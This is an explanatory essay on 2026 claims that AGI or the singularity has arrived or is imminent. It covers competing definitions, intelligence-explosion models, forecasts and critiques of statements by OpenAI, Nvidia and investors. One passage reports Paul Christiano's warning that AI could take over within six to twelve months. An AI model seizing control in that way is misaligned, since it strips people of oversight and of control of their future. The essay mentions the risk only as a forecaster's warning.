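# Claims that AGI or the singularity is already here or due by 2026: the evidence, the range of views and the interests of the speakers

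## What people mean by AGI, the singularity and a timeline

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across a wide range of mental work. Researchers adopted the term in the 2000s to distinguish this goal from "narrow" AI, such as a chess program, which does one job. They never agreed on how wide the range must be, how well the system must perform, or which people to compare it with. This began to matter a good deal in 2026, because well-informed people looked at the same systems and came to incompatible conclusions.

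Some people thought AGI had already arrived, while others thought it was close or decades away. In September, Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* reported that OpenAI was presenting its new model, Astra, as AGI or the last step before it. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI had been here since the first large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks would exist before 2028. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing survey of specialists, had a median date of 2050 for a strict version of AGI.

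Part of the disagreement about AGI is over definitions, and that part is easier to resolve than the rest. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, attributes some of the disagreement to differing definitions, but by no means all of it. It notes that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, still reach very different conclusions.

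### What a definition has to settle

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 Charter, where AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company has not kept to it strictly. Its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the looser phrase "generally smarter than humans", and according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published that year put less weight on AGI. The Charter's wording is still the usual point of reference, but it leaves several things open.

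Definitions of AGI based on "most" work leave open which tasks count. "Most" could refer to occupations, hours or wages, and a system that excelled at well-paid desk jobs might meet the definition if work is measured by wages but not if it is measured by hours. Other definitions don't refer to the economy. Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, whose definition requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers have gone further and listed mental abilities, with a score for each.

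Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare AI with. Claude and GPT could already do things that most humans cannot, but Todd finds a comparison with randomly chosen people uninteresting, since employers do not hire at random. Researchers at Google DeepMind instead compare AI with skilled adults. They define "competent AGI" as beating the median skilled adult, "expert AGI" as beating 90 per cent of them, and superintelligence as beating them all. A model could reach the lowest of these levels years before the highest, and headline writers might call either one AGI.

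The Charter doesn't mention cost. A system that outperformed accountants but cost fifty times an accountant's salary would fit the Charter's wording and change accountancy very little. For one of his own milestones, Todd therefore requires the AI to do the work for no more than a skilled human would charge.

Reliability is harder to define. The evaluation group METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (timed by how long it takes a human) that the model completes at a given success rate. A model that completes day-long tasks half the time may complete only much shorter ones 80 per cent of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), wondered whether a horizon of one month at 80 per cent success would be enough for full automation of coding, or whether it would take a horizon of a hundred years.

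The last choice is whether to count physical work. The DeepMind grades exclude it, but the Charter refers to economically valuable work, which includes jobs such as nursing and plumbing. Counting physical work can only make the arrival date later.

These choices can shift a forecast by more than most disagreements about the technology do. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better than people, without help, was 2047. For machines that could take over every occupation completely it was 2116, though the two milestones seem nearly equivalent. Specialists can also be inconsistent in their use of terms. Sarma and colleagues use the survey term "high-level machine intelligence" in one place for machines that outperform humans at every task, and in another for machines that do most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower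 bar.

Sarma and colleagues also separate three dates that a single word can refer to: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people use it widely; and when it measurably changes productivity, work or security. American factories adopted electric power two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than wiring, so the gap for AI may be much shorter. Even so, a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

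### The intelligence explosion and the singularity

Much of the excitement and fear about AGI is about what might follow it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine able to "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He declined to guess what principles the later machines would follow, since ultraintelligent machines would design them.

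The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge built on this idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He describes the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules", brought about by greater-than-human intelligence in a computer, a network, a close union of person and machine, or an improved brain. Ray Kurzweil popularized the word with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), where it means a future period in which technology changes so fast and so deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He bases this on long exponential trends in computing and other technologies, and expects people to merge with their machines. He also distinguishes AGI from the singularity, predicting human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. People often use "singularity" more loosely to mean only the start of an intelligence explosion.

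Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow. His argument does not establish that, because it leaves out how hard each improvement is compared with the one before. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, lays out the standard way of modelling the question. Let A be the capability of AI, and suppose that it grows at the rate

dA/dt = kAʳ

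where k is a constant and r measures how strongly better AI speeds up further improvement. If r is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling of A takes the same time. If r is ½, improvements get harder faster than the AI gets better at finding them, and each doubling takes about 41 per cent longer than the last. If r is 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so that if the first takes a year, the whole infinite series is over within two. The curve then has a vertical asymptote, which is a singularity in the mathematician's sense. Nobody expects a real quantity to become infinite; the model would stop fitting before then, as some limit took hold.

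According to the same paper, the asymptote looks harder to reach than it did in earlier models. If growth follows A log A, for example, it outpaces every exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Each trip around the loop, in which AI improves AI and the improved version goes to work, also takes time. If that time has a fixed minimum, there can be no asymptote, however large the gain from each trip.

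AGI could therefore exist without an intelligence explosion. A system might outperform people at most paid work and still be mediocre at AI research, which is a tiny part of the economy. It might be excellent at research but limited by a shortage of computing power, because new ideas have to be tested in experiments that need chips. Or good ideas might run out faster than the AI improved. Vinge allowed for an outcome of roughly this kind, in which hardware becomes very powerful but there is no runaway and progress eventually ends.

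The reverse is also possible. Todd points out that AI might automate AI research before it could do most other jobs. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines runaway AI progress driven by better software alone, which would use existing chips and so would not have to wait for new factories.

### Four claims that people run together

Public argument about AGI tends to mix four claims which need different evidence.

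The claim that *AGI exists* is about the present, so it can be checked, but only against a definition. Todd went through the most prominent definitions early in 2026 and concluded that AGI did not exist. Agüera y Arcas says it does, because he treats generality as separate from skill. By his account, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first language models were general but barely articulate. The two could agree on everything a given model can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

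That *AGI will exist by some date* is a forecast. It inherits all the trouble with definitions and adds uncertainty about the future.

The claim that *AI is now speeding up AI research* is about what happens inside a few companies, and it is measurable in principle. Lifland and colleagues start from a METR estimate that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, and they attribute a speed-up of 1.7 times to AI. If that figure were exactly right and never changed, ten years of progress would take just under six, which would be a large change for the industry but not an intelligence explosion.

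Good's claim that *the speed-up will feed on itself* is about the shape of the curve from here on. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group to which Lifland and Kokotajlo belong, modelled what would happen if AI did all the research and only "research taste" kept improving, meaning skill at choosing research directions and at selecting and interpreting experiments. Successive doublings of the speed-up came faster in 38 per cent of the simulations. In the median case each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the last. More chips and better coding would help in practice, and the group has since become much more bullish. But the example shows how much the two claims differ, because even with research fully automated, better taste alone did not produce a runaway in most of the simulations.

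A laboratory head's report that AI has doubled the pace of research is no evidence that AGI exists, and only some evidence that the pace will keep rising.

### How to read a timeline

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach some milestone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, lists six answers in current use to the question "Time until what?" They range from the first system with a particular capability, through the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Two people with "short timelines" may therefore mean different milestones.

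It also helps to ask for a forecaster's whole probability distribution. Forecasters usually give a median, the date by which they think the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived, but a median doesn't show how likely they think much earlier or later dates are. The following example uses two invented forecasters, Ana and Ben, at the end of 2026.

| Chance that AGI exists by the end of | Ana | Ben |
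|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 30% | 3% |
| 2032 | 50% | 50% |
| 2040 | 65% | 90% |
| 2060 | 80% | 99% |

Ana and Ben would both tell a journalist "2032", their median date. But Ana thinks AGI within two years is ten times as likely as Ben does, and she also thinks it far more likely that AGI will still be missing in 2060. The difference matters to a government deciding what to prepare for by 2028. If 2028 passes without AGI and neither has learned anything else, Ana's median moves to 2040, because half of her remaining 70 points of probability lie beyond that year. Ben's median hardly moves. Ana's eight-year shift follows from her original numbers, though it can look like an admission of error.

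Real forecasts can be as lopsided as Ana's. In December 2025 Eli Lifland's median for the full automation of coding was mid-2032, with a 10 per cent chance of it by mid-2027 and a 10 per cent chance of it only after 2085. With such a long tail, the most likely year falls well before the median. This difference caused some confusion about *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), whose scenario had AI overtaking people in 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

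A forecast may also be conditional. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project announced that its future dates would assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervening to slow it. The group admitted that it had been unclear about this before and that its members had been making different assumptions. Its older and newer dates are therefore not quite comparable, and the newer ones will be too early for anyone who expects regulation to slow development.

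### The superhuman AI researcher and top-expert-dominating AI

Because "AGI" is so elastic, the AI Futures Project mostly forecasts narrower milestones. Two of them have become common currency.

A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) is, roughly, AI so good at AI research that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the best human researchers in the world and no AI. Under the group's stricter working definition, the system, if placed in a present-day AI project, must show as much research taste as a staff made up entirely of people at the level of the top researcher, while using 1 per cent of the company's computing power. It must also be able to take over all the coding using 5 per cent. The definition does not require it to be good at other work, such as law or medicine.

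Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is what the group means by "AGI" in its charts, equals or beats the best human specialists in nearly every kind of mental work. Under the working definition, the system could fully automate 95 per cent of the jobs that people in the United States do remotely, given the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare. It need not do them all at once, but it must be able to do any tenth of them on half of the country's AI computing power. This definition settles most of the questions that the Charter leaves open, including cost, and it excludes physical work.

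The argument that SAR leads to TED-AI relies on the claim that faster AI research produces AI that speeds up research further. Mowshowitz expects a SAR to lead quickly to a TED-AI, because the company that has one will use it to build better AI. The group's 2025 simulations had a wider range of outcomes, from reaching superintelligence a few months after SAR to an intelligence explosion that stalled until more computing power was available. The group calls the step in its forecast from research ability to general ability very rough, so its dates for TED-AI deserve less confidence than its dates for SAR.

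People who share a precise definition can still disagree about timing. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought a SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed things down. Eight days later, Mowshowitz used the same evidence and definition but put the chance at under 50 per cent, though "not so far under".

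## Public statements in 2026, from “already here” to “decades away”

Most of the people who announced in 2026 that AGI had arrived used their own definition, and some gave none. They also disagreed about when it had arrived. The venture capital firm Sequoia Capital thought AGI had come by January, while Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, expected people to later date it to around September. Agüera y Arcas dates it to the first large language models, years earlier. Because their dates differ so much, they probably mean different things by AGI.

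### Arrival claims before Astra

Sequoia Capital wrote in *2026*, an essay published in January and aimed mainly at company founders, that "AGI is here, now". The firm defined AGI as "the ability to figure things out" and conceded that this imprecise definition would not settle any philosophical debates. The writers described themselves as investors with no authority to propose a technical definition.

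Sequoia compares an AI agent with a capable employee. Someone who can figure things out has some knowledge, can reason about it, and can keep trying until something works. By Sequoia's account, AI gained these abilities one at a time. Training on huge amounts of text gave models the knowledge behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. Reasoning came in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem before answering. Persistence came around the start of 2026, when Claude Code and other coding agents could work for long stretches and correct their own mistakes.

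Sequoia gave the example of a founder who asks an agent to find someone to manage relations with software developers. The agent starts with job titles on LinkedIn, finds that they reveal little about who is good at the work, and turns to recordings of conference talks. It checks which speakers have a real following on Twitter and picks out those who have been posting less, which might mean they are losing interest in their current job. It then rules out two of the remaining three and drafts an email to the last, all in 31 minutes. The story shows persistence and some ingenuity, but it doesn't show that the agent chose well, since a person who posts less may just be busy.

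Sequoia admitted that agents still hallucinate, lose track of what they are doing and sometimes go confidently down the wrong path. It estimated that they could work reliably for about half an hour. It then extended the trend in METR's time horizons, which were doubling about every seven months. Half an hour becomes eight hours after four doublings, or 28 months, so agents would manage an expert's full day of work in 2028. On the same trend, Sequoia expected them to manage a year of work by 2034 and a century by 2037. METR's later estimate that Anthropic was progressing at twice its historical rate makes those dates look too late. But in January, someone who thought AGI must be able to do a year's work unaided could have accepted Sequoia's facts and forecast and concluded that AGI was eight years away.

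In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, first claimed that AGI had arrived, in answer to a question that defined AGI in an unusual way. According to Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him whether AI would be able to start a technology company and build it to a value of $1 billion within the next five to 20 years. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI." He then pointed out that Fridman had said a billion but "didn't say forever".

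That qualification makes the claim much weaker, since a company can be worth a billion dollars for a few weeks because of one popular product. Later in the conversation, Huang put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". The two remarks are consistent if he thought AI could produce a commercial hit but not a company like his own, though few people who saw only the words "achieved AGI" would have guessed that. Kahn adds that Fridman's definition is narrower than most, because a business can succeed without using every human ability. Days earlier, researchers at Google DeepMind had proposed a much harder standard: AI must match the median adult in each of ten mental faculties. Kahn thought the best models of the time fell short of it.

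Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, made a stronger claim than Huang. On Joe Rogan's podcast, some months before Astra came out, he said of AGI, "We crossed that about 3 months ago." According to TechRadar's *‘We crossed that about 3 months ago’*, he thought several companies had reached AGI at the same time, with GPT-5.5, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.0, and he called these models "as smart as a person". He based this on his own experience, saying that 99 per cent of the time he got a better answer from AI than he would from almost any expert he could talk to.

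This is good evidence that the models gave excellent answers, but weaker evidence that they could do the experts' jobs, because experts also have to notice problems that nobody has asked about and see a piece of work through. Sequoia had made a similar distinction when it called the AI products of 2023 and 2024 "talkers" and predicted that those of 2026 and 2027 would be "doers". Models of that generation also did badly on at least one kind of task. In the ARC-AGI-3 test, a model must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out for itself what to do. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* that GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out after the models that Andreessen named, scored only 7.8 per cent on this test.

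Andreessen also dismissed the worry that AI would replace workers. He compared AI to electricity and computers, and expected demand to keep growing along with productivity. His view would be harder to believe if AI outperformed people at most economically valuable work, as OpenAI's Charter requires of AGI. His own definition requires only that AI be as smart as a person and doesn't specify how much of a person's job it must be able to do.

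### How OpenAI's leaders changed their wording

Sam Altman was using the term AGI with some reluctance before 2026. In January 2025 he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", but around the same time he told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, he wrote, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He was claiming that a process had begun, which could be true even if no existing system was as capable as a person.

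In early April 2026 Brockman still stopped short of saying that AGI had arrived. He was "basically 70 to 80% there", according to Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI says 70% to 80% we’re to AGI*, who contrasted this with a prominent cognitive scientist's view that AI was nowhere close. Buntz took the percentage as a measure of how close AI was to AGI, but "I'm 70 to 80 per cent there" could also mean that Brockman was 70 to 80 per cent convinced. If it does measure how close AI is, it doesn't show whether the remaining 20 to 30 per cent is harder than the rest.

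In July, Altman sounded closer to claiming that AGI had arrived. On the podcast *Invest Like the Best*, he said he thought AGI was very close and GPT-5.6, the model before Astra, was near the threshold, according to *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, a Chinese account by 龙. He also admitted that he might be too confident about OpenAI's progress and its coming models.

Shortly before Astra's release, Altman was asked on another podcast, *Sources*, how significant it would be to declare AGI. He said it would have no significance. He called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term", though he also thought it was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence" than about whether they had reached AGI. If progress is continuous, AGI has no natural threshold,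 and where someone sets one reveals little about the systems on either side of it.

When OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, its president, Greg Brockman, announced the arrival of AGI, a step its chief executive had just called insignificant. Brockman made the claim in several ways at a press briefing, some much stronger than others, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He suggested that people might look back in a few years and ask when AGI was created, and said "I think it might be about this model" (Fried, 2026, *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Forlini reports a more defensive version, that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". His most direct statement was "I think we're there", which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, repeats from the *Washington Post*.

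Headlines attributed the claim to OpenAI, but Brockman was giving a personal opinion and left readers to decide whether Astra qualified. He did not apply a definition to the model, so nobody could check his claim as they might check whether Astra met the Charter's terms.

His reason for choosing Astra was that it could use a computer much as a person does. Until then, as he explained in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, AI could use most software only through a "connector", code that someone had to write for each program. Connectors often covered only some of a program's functions, and many programs had no way to attach one. A model that reads the screen and works the mouse and keyboard can in principle use any program a person can. Brockman had wanted to build such a system since 2015.

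This is a serious argument about breadth, since a great deal of paid work now happens on a computer, but it doesn't establish how well Astra does that work. Fried noted at the launch that it was not yet clear whether the model could handle advanced real-world tasks without critical errors. OpenAI's demonstrations included formatting a contract, laying out a circuit board and drafting a tax return, all tasks where one mistake can spoil the result.

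In the Stratechery interview, recorded before the launch, Brockman was less definite about which model would count. "Maybe it was the previous model, maybe it's Astra, maybe it's the next model," he said, but somewhere in that range OpenAI would "cross most people's AGI threshold". He also admitted that the company had expected a moment that everyone would recognise as AGI, and that "it hasn't played out like that at all".

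The interviewer proposed his own test, whether a model can keep learning after its training ends. Today's models mostly make up for not doing so by writing notes to themselves and reading them later. Brockman cared whether the system could learn from its user and adapt, and thought it was a detail whether memories are stored in notes or in the model's "weights", the numbers that training adjusts. He said notes had worked far better than people in the field expected two years earlier, when many thought models would need to take in very long texts at once. He did not answer the underlying question, whether notes could eventually replace the kind of learning that turns a new employee into an experienced one.

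Four days after the launch, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived" with Astra. Information Age dates the post to Monday 7 September. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) notes that OpenAI had trained the model on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia makes. Huang had already announced AGI in March, when the best models were much weaker. Both announcements can be right only if he changed his definition of AGI in between.

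### Objections to the September claims

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI Institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities. He promised to eat his hat if nobody found "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do that Astra fails at". Unlike most statements in this debate, his is easy to test. But finding such a task would refute only the claim that Astra matches people at everything. The Charter requires only "most" valuable work, which a system could do while failing at some things any child can do.

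Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to the definitions. She argued that the Charter's definition contains a value judgement, because what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. She thought OpenAI's looser phrase, "generally smarter than humans", was too vague to measure. She did not believe that Astra was AGI, because no definition was stable enough to judge it by. Her argument undermines Brockman's confidence, but it also implies that nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI, so it supports suspending judgement better than it supports denial.

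Both also thought people were reading too much into test results. Brockman had highlighted Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which was 99.9 per cent with a special harness (software that gives a model tools and memory) and 66 per cent with the standard one. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, called this meaningful progress towards generalisation but added that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Walsh pointed out that the test measures how efficiently a system adapts to something new, which is only one part of intelligence.

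Some researchers who worked on AGI before companies took up the term were also unconvinced. Ben Goertzel, who helped establish the term in the early 2000s, told Musser that Astra was faster than he was but had not done anything for him that he couldn't do himself, and that it still lacked a creative spark. The first point is a weak argument against AGI, because a machine that could do whatever a leading researcher like Goertzel can do, only faster, would meet almost any definition based on human ability. The lack of a creative spark does count against Astra, if it means that Goertzel can do things Astra cannot.

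Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, objected that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, or use vast computing power to answer simple questions. He thinks it should learn better than people do after reading far less. His standard concerns how a system becomes capable, while most other definitions consider only what it can do.

M.G. Siegler, who writes the technology newsletter Spyglass, doubted that people would look back on Astra's release as the moment AGI arrived. He thought it might matter much more that, as the launch revealed, OpenAI had for the first time given earlier models a significant role in supervising the training of a new one. If such work accelerated, he wrote, it could be the real start of a takeoff.

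### Forecasts from people outside the companies

Two months after Astra's release, the public argument had moved from whether AGI was here to how fast AI would improve in 2027. METR's report on Anthropic had led many people, including the AI Futures Project, to revise their timelines. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected the new views on 18 November. He thought it "a clear mistake" to see no real chance in 2027 of superintelligence, by which he roughly meant AI that does nearly everything better than people. He also thought some people were overreacting by treating it as the expected outcome for that year. He would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

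Mowshowitz thought most of those revising their timelines should have done so months earlier. He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving, and that METR, an outside evaluator, had mostly confirmed it. Others had a reason to wait for METR, which has less to gain than a company does from reporting fast progress. But anyone who already believed the companies should have changed their timeline only a little after METR's confirmation.

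Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, gave the most alarming view of the month in three days of talks and an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. By Mowshowitz's account, Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. He wants development to pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Mowshowitz calls the takeover "potential" and gives no probability in his summary, so this is a warning about what could happen, which someone might reasonably issue while putting the odds at one in ten. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, according to Mowshowitz.

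The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's median forecast of 2050 is at the far end of the range, more than 20 years after the period Christiano warned about.

### Which disagreements are about words

Many of these people would disagree less if they used the same definition of AGI. Todd and Sequoia reached opposite conclusions in early 2026, but their standards differed so much that they did not contradict each other. Bach and Agüera y Arcas agree that language models are trained on an enormous amount of text, but no experiment would settle their disagreement over whether to call the models general. Agüera y Arcas does because there is no fixed limit to what people can ask them to do, while Bach does not because they learn so inefficiently.

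Part of the trouble is that some people have raised the standard for AGI while others have lowered it. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, or even consciousness. Sequoia and Fridman lowered the standard by asking only for an agent that can figure things out or a company that is briefly worth a billion dollars. Speakers can now choose a definition that AI already meets or one that it may never meet.

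The dispute over whether language models can reach human-level intelligence is mostly empirical, since the two sides make different predictions and events should eventually favour one of them. In April Brockman considered the question settled. He said the GPT line of models "is going to go to AGI" and that OpenAI had "line of sight" to it, The Decoder reported. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, argue that language models alone will not be enough.

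Brockman and LeCun could still disagree about the result of this test, because it depends on what "alone" means. Today's models write themselves notes, and Agüera y Arcas points out that they can call on other software to make up for their weak spots. If a system of that kind matched people at everything, Brockman could credit the language model while LeCun objected that it had needed help. They would have to agree in advance on which additions count.

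The disagreement over whether a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 is more clearly factual, and by the end of that year it should be fairly clear who was right.

A single scale from "already here" to "decades away" doesn't show how much change each person expects. Andreessen thinks AGI is here and that people will keep their jobs. Christiano thinks that people could lose control of the future within a year, and his warning doesn't depend on whether any present system is AGI. For someone deciding what to prepare for, the difference between those two expectations matters far more than whether Astra is AGI.

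| Speaker | Date (2026) | Claim | Definition used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequoia Capital | January | "AGI is here, now" | The ability to figure things out |
| Jensen Huang | March | "I think we've achieved AGI" | AI that could build a company worth $1 billion, if only briefly |
| Greg Brockman | Early April | "Basically 70 to 80% there" | None of his own reported |
| Marc Andreessen | Before Astra | "We crossed that about 3 months ago" | AI as smart as a person |
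| Sam Altman | Shortly before 3 September | "Sort of" here, or "close, at least" | None; he calls the term poorly defined |
| Greg Brockman | 3 September | "I think we're there" | Left to the reader |
| Jensen Huang | 7 September | "AGI has arrived" | None reported |
| Toby Walsh | September | Would be amazed if Astra qualified | Matching all human cognitive capabilities |
| Blaise Agüera y Arcas | September | AGI came with the first large language models | Generality, separate from skill |
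| Paul Christiano | November | AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | Does not depend on a definition of AGI |
| Dwarkesh Patel | November | Superintelligence by 2030 | None reported |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | 18 November | Somewhat under 50 per cent for 2027 | Superhuman AI researcher |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 2026 | Median date of 2050 | A strict version of AGI |

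## The argument that present systems already have general intelligence

Many of the people who said in 2026 that AGI had arrived build AI, sell chips for it or invest in it, but academics made the most careful argument for the same conclusion. In early February, *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary arguing that it does, by the philosopher of science Eddy Keming Chen, the machine learning theorist Mikhail Belkin, the linguist and computer scientist Leon Bergen, and David Danks, who works on data science and philosophy.

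Others had made similar claims in 2023. Microsoft researchers who had tried GPT-4 before its release called their paper *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. Later that year, Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig went further in *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema. They compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, which dates from 1945. Today's computers are much faster and more reliable, but ENIAC was already general because people could program it with loops and conditional instructions. The comparison does not show how well a general system performs the tasks it attempts. Chen and colleagues tried to show that the models of 2026 performed well enough, and across a broad enough range of tasks, to count as generally intelligent.

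### How the argument runs

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. As Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence *is* here* summarises their argument, this definition leaves unclear which human it means. If the standard is the combined ability of all the world's experts, no individual has ever met it. Most physicists have no insights to match Einstein's, but people still consider them intelligent.

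They therefore define general intelligence as sufficient breadth and depth. Breadth means ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work. Depth means doing well in those domains, not just engaging with them superficially. They set no exact threshold, because they think any would be arbitrary, and instead rely on clear cases, such as people, who have general intelligence, and pocket calculators, which do not.

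On this definition, a system can have general intelligence without being perfect, mastering every subject, thinking the way people do or surpassing them. Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California San Diego, points out that people aren't considered less intelligent because they can't control eight arms independently, as an octopus can.

People judge whether others understand things by talking to them and seeing how they solve problems, not by looking inside their heads, and Chen and colleagues want to judge machines in the same way. They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation, roughly what Alan Turing proposed as a test in 1950. The middle tier, expert level, includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative and practical reasoning. The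 highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. Chen and colleagues thought the best models had already reached the expert tier.

Chen states the conclusion as a conditional: "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs [large language models] do too". Someone who thinks even people lack general intelligence can therefore accept the whole argument. The commentary mentions this view and sets it aside.

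The argument works well against anyone who says that Claude can't be AGI because it isn't Einstein. But it overlooks how much people have in common. Differences in what people can do come mostly from training and talent, and almost any adult can start an unfamiliar job, do it badly for a month and be competent within a year. A machine that couldn't do this would lack something that ordinary people have, and pointing out that no human can do everything wouldn't answer that objection. So the argument depends largely on whether present models lack any ability that nearly all people share.

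### The objections that Chen and colleagues answer

Learning is the most obvious candidate for an ability that present systems lack. Children pick up a concept from a few examples, whereas a language model needs an enormous amount of text. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a year. This is true of chess, but a player who needs ten years for each new game will struggle when the game changes. A better reply is that models learn slowly only during training. Once trained, they can pick up a new pattern from a few examples in the user's request. It is less clear whether this can replace what a person learns over months in a job.

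Another objection is that models hallucinate. Chen and colleagues reply that people are intelligent even though they have false memories and cognitive biases and often state falsehoods confidently. A reader of Daily Nous, the philosophy site that published *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, objected that a philosophy professor can usually tell you where their knowledge ends, while a model's errors are unpredictable. This difference matters in practice, because a person who knows when they are guessing needs much less checking, but it may not show that models lack an ability intelligence requires, since people are often overconfident too.

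Chen and colleagues concede that present models don't form their own goals and usually act only when a user asks. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but did nothing unless consulted. Critics objected that in an open-ended situation nobody has specified the task, so an intelligent agent has to work out what is worth doing. One participant in the discussion at Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026) replied that models already set themselves subgoals and return to them after a dead end. The participant also thought the lack of independent goals was probably a product choice, because companies want their models to be predictable. Subgoals may be enough for most paid work, since employees also pursue aims that someone else has chosen.

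Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Daniel Story, another reader of Daily Nous, pointed out that the commentary starts from the tasks that humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body, so it is odd for it to call the objection biased towards humans. Definitions that exclude physical work avoid this problem.

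Other critics say that models know only words and have no model of the world. Chen and colleagues think that a world model requires only the ability to predict what would happen if circumstances were different, and that language captures much about reality. On his blog, the legal philosopher Brian Leiter offered as a counterexample law professors' finding that models decide cases more like law students than like judges. He thinks this is because judges' written opinions leave out some of their real reasons, such as their views on social policy, so a model trained on the opinions isn't exposed to them. Another participant replied that this shows a lack of knowledge, not of intelligence. That seems right, although the distinction may not matter to a client who wants to know how a judge will rule.

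### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He imagined a look-up table large enough to contain a good reply to anything a person might type. It would pass every typed test, but nobody would call it intelligent. In his view, people credit one another with intelligence because they have reason to think that others produce their answers in a similar way to themselves. By analogy, a shopper can normally recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that many people have been making imitation fruit.

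Maudlin's table shows that intelligent behaviour is not the same as intelligence, but Chen and colleagues need only the weaker claim that behaviour is good evidence of intelligence. The table would have to be larger than the visible universe, so no real system works that way. Maudlin considers this irrelevant and says language models prove that an unintelligent system can be much smaller, but the two sides disagree about whether language models are unintelligent. Researchers can also examine how models work internally. The participants at Leiter Reports cited evidence that models plan ahead and contain mechanisms for picking up new patterns, as well as some negative results about their models of the world. If people should use all the available evidence, as Maudlin says, they should include these mixed findings.

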